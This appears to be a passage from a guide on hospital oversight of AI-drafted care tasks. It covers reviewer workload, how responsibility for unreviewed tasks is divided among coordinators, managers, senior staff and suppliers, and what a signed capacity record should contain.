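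In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance covers governance, local monitoring, training and reporting of safety problems, but it does not cap the number of outputs a person may review. Regulators can cap a reviewer's workload, as the federal limit on cervical slides shows. Hospitals should check the current wording of the guidance with a lawyer, because agencies can revise it quickly.

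### Who answers for an unreviewed task

Suppose a coordinator with 40 drafted tasks and 120 minutes to review them accepts one without reading it, and the patient goes for the wrong scan. The log contains the coordinator's name, so an inquiry will probably start with the coordinator. But at 5 minutes per task, the coordinator had time to review only 24, so the caseload made it unavoidable that 16 would go unreviewed, even though the coordinator chose which ones.

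Coordinators should be accountable for failing to open a record when they had time, and for recording a review that they did not do. The software needs a "not reviewed" button beside "accept" and "dismiss" so that they can record honestly when they have not reviewed a task. A coordinator who uses it has told the manager that there is too little time for review, and the manager then has to act on it.

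The manager is responsible for setting a caseload that the measured review time could not support. If the manager reported the shortage and senior staff refused both more coordinators and a shorter list, responsibility moves to senior staff. Articles 14 and 26 place duties on suppliers and on the organisations that use the systems, not on individual reviewers. Wells and Park write that nurses often receive no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

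The supplier is responsible for faults the hospital could not reasonably have found, such as an unannounced update that makes drafts less accurate. It also shares responsibility if it promised that staff would review every task, knowing the expected volume made this impossible. A contract can require notice of updates, access to logs and a way to pause one kind of task without stopping the rest.

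Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of the whole system, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. A coordinator can do the first. Someone else has to notice if the error rate doubles after an update, and someone has to be able to make the supplier fix it. If the hospital has not named these people, it cannot fairly blame the coordinator for not doing their work.

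How a court would divide liability depends on the country, the contracts and the facts. In the Cigna litigation over PxDx, the courts have not yet decided even how closely a medical director must look at a claim.

### The written record of capacity

Organisations often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume that this is enough, IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns. A chart shows who is supposed to review tasks, but not whether they can. A capacity record adds the figures. For the drafted list with released reminders, its first part might look like this:

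| Entry | Average day, all six present |
|---|---|
| Tasks listed | 240 |
| Measured time for a proper review | 5 minutes |
| Time needed to review everything | 20 hours |
| Protected review time | 12 hours |
| Tasks released without review | 100 appointment reminders |
| Time needed for the other 140 | 11 hours 40 minutes |
| Released tasks sampled | 4 |

The plan works only when nobody is away. With one coordinator absent, the team can review 120 of the 140 tasks and none of the reminders. In the staffing example, somebody was away on nearly half of all days. The record therefore needs a second column for a day with an absence and a third for the busiest day of the week.

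The rest of the record should contain:

- the software version, the threshold and the kinds of task covered
- how the team measured review time, on which dates and with how many tasks
- the age of the oldest open task and the number marked "not reviewed"
- the estimated number of needed contacts that the threshold or daily cap leaves out
- the latest results of second reviews and seeded errors, with sample sizes
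- the reason for releasing each kind of task without review, and the name of the person who approved it
- the levels of backlog, error rate or absence that require action, and what the action is
- the people who can pause the list, including at night and at weekends
- any objections from coordinators, in their own words

A senior manager who controls the budget should sign the record, because the person who runs the team may be unable to add staff. The signature should expire after a fixed period, such as three months, or immediately if the software is updated, the threshold changes or the team loses a coordinator. If nobody is willing to sign for the number of tasks that will go unreviewed, the hospital should shorten the list or switch it off until someone is.
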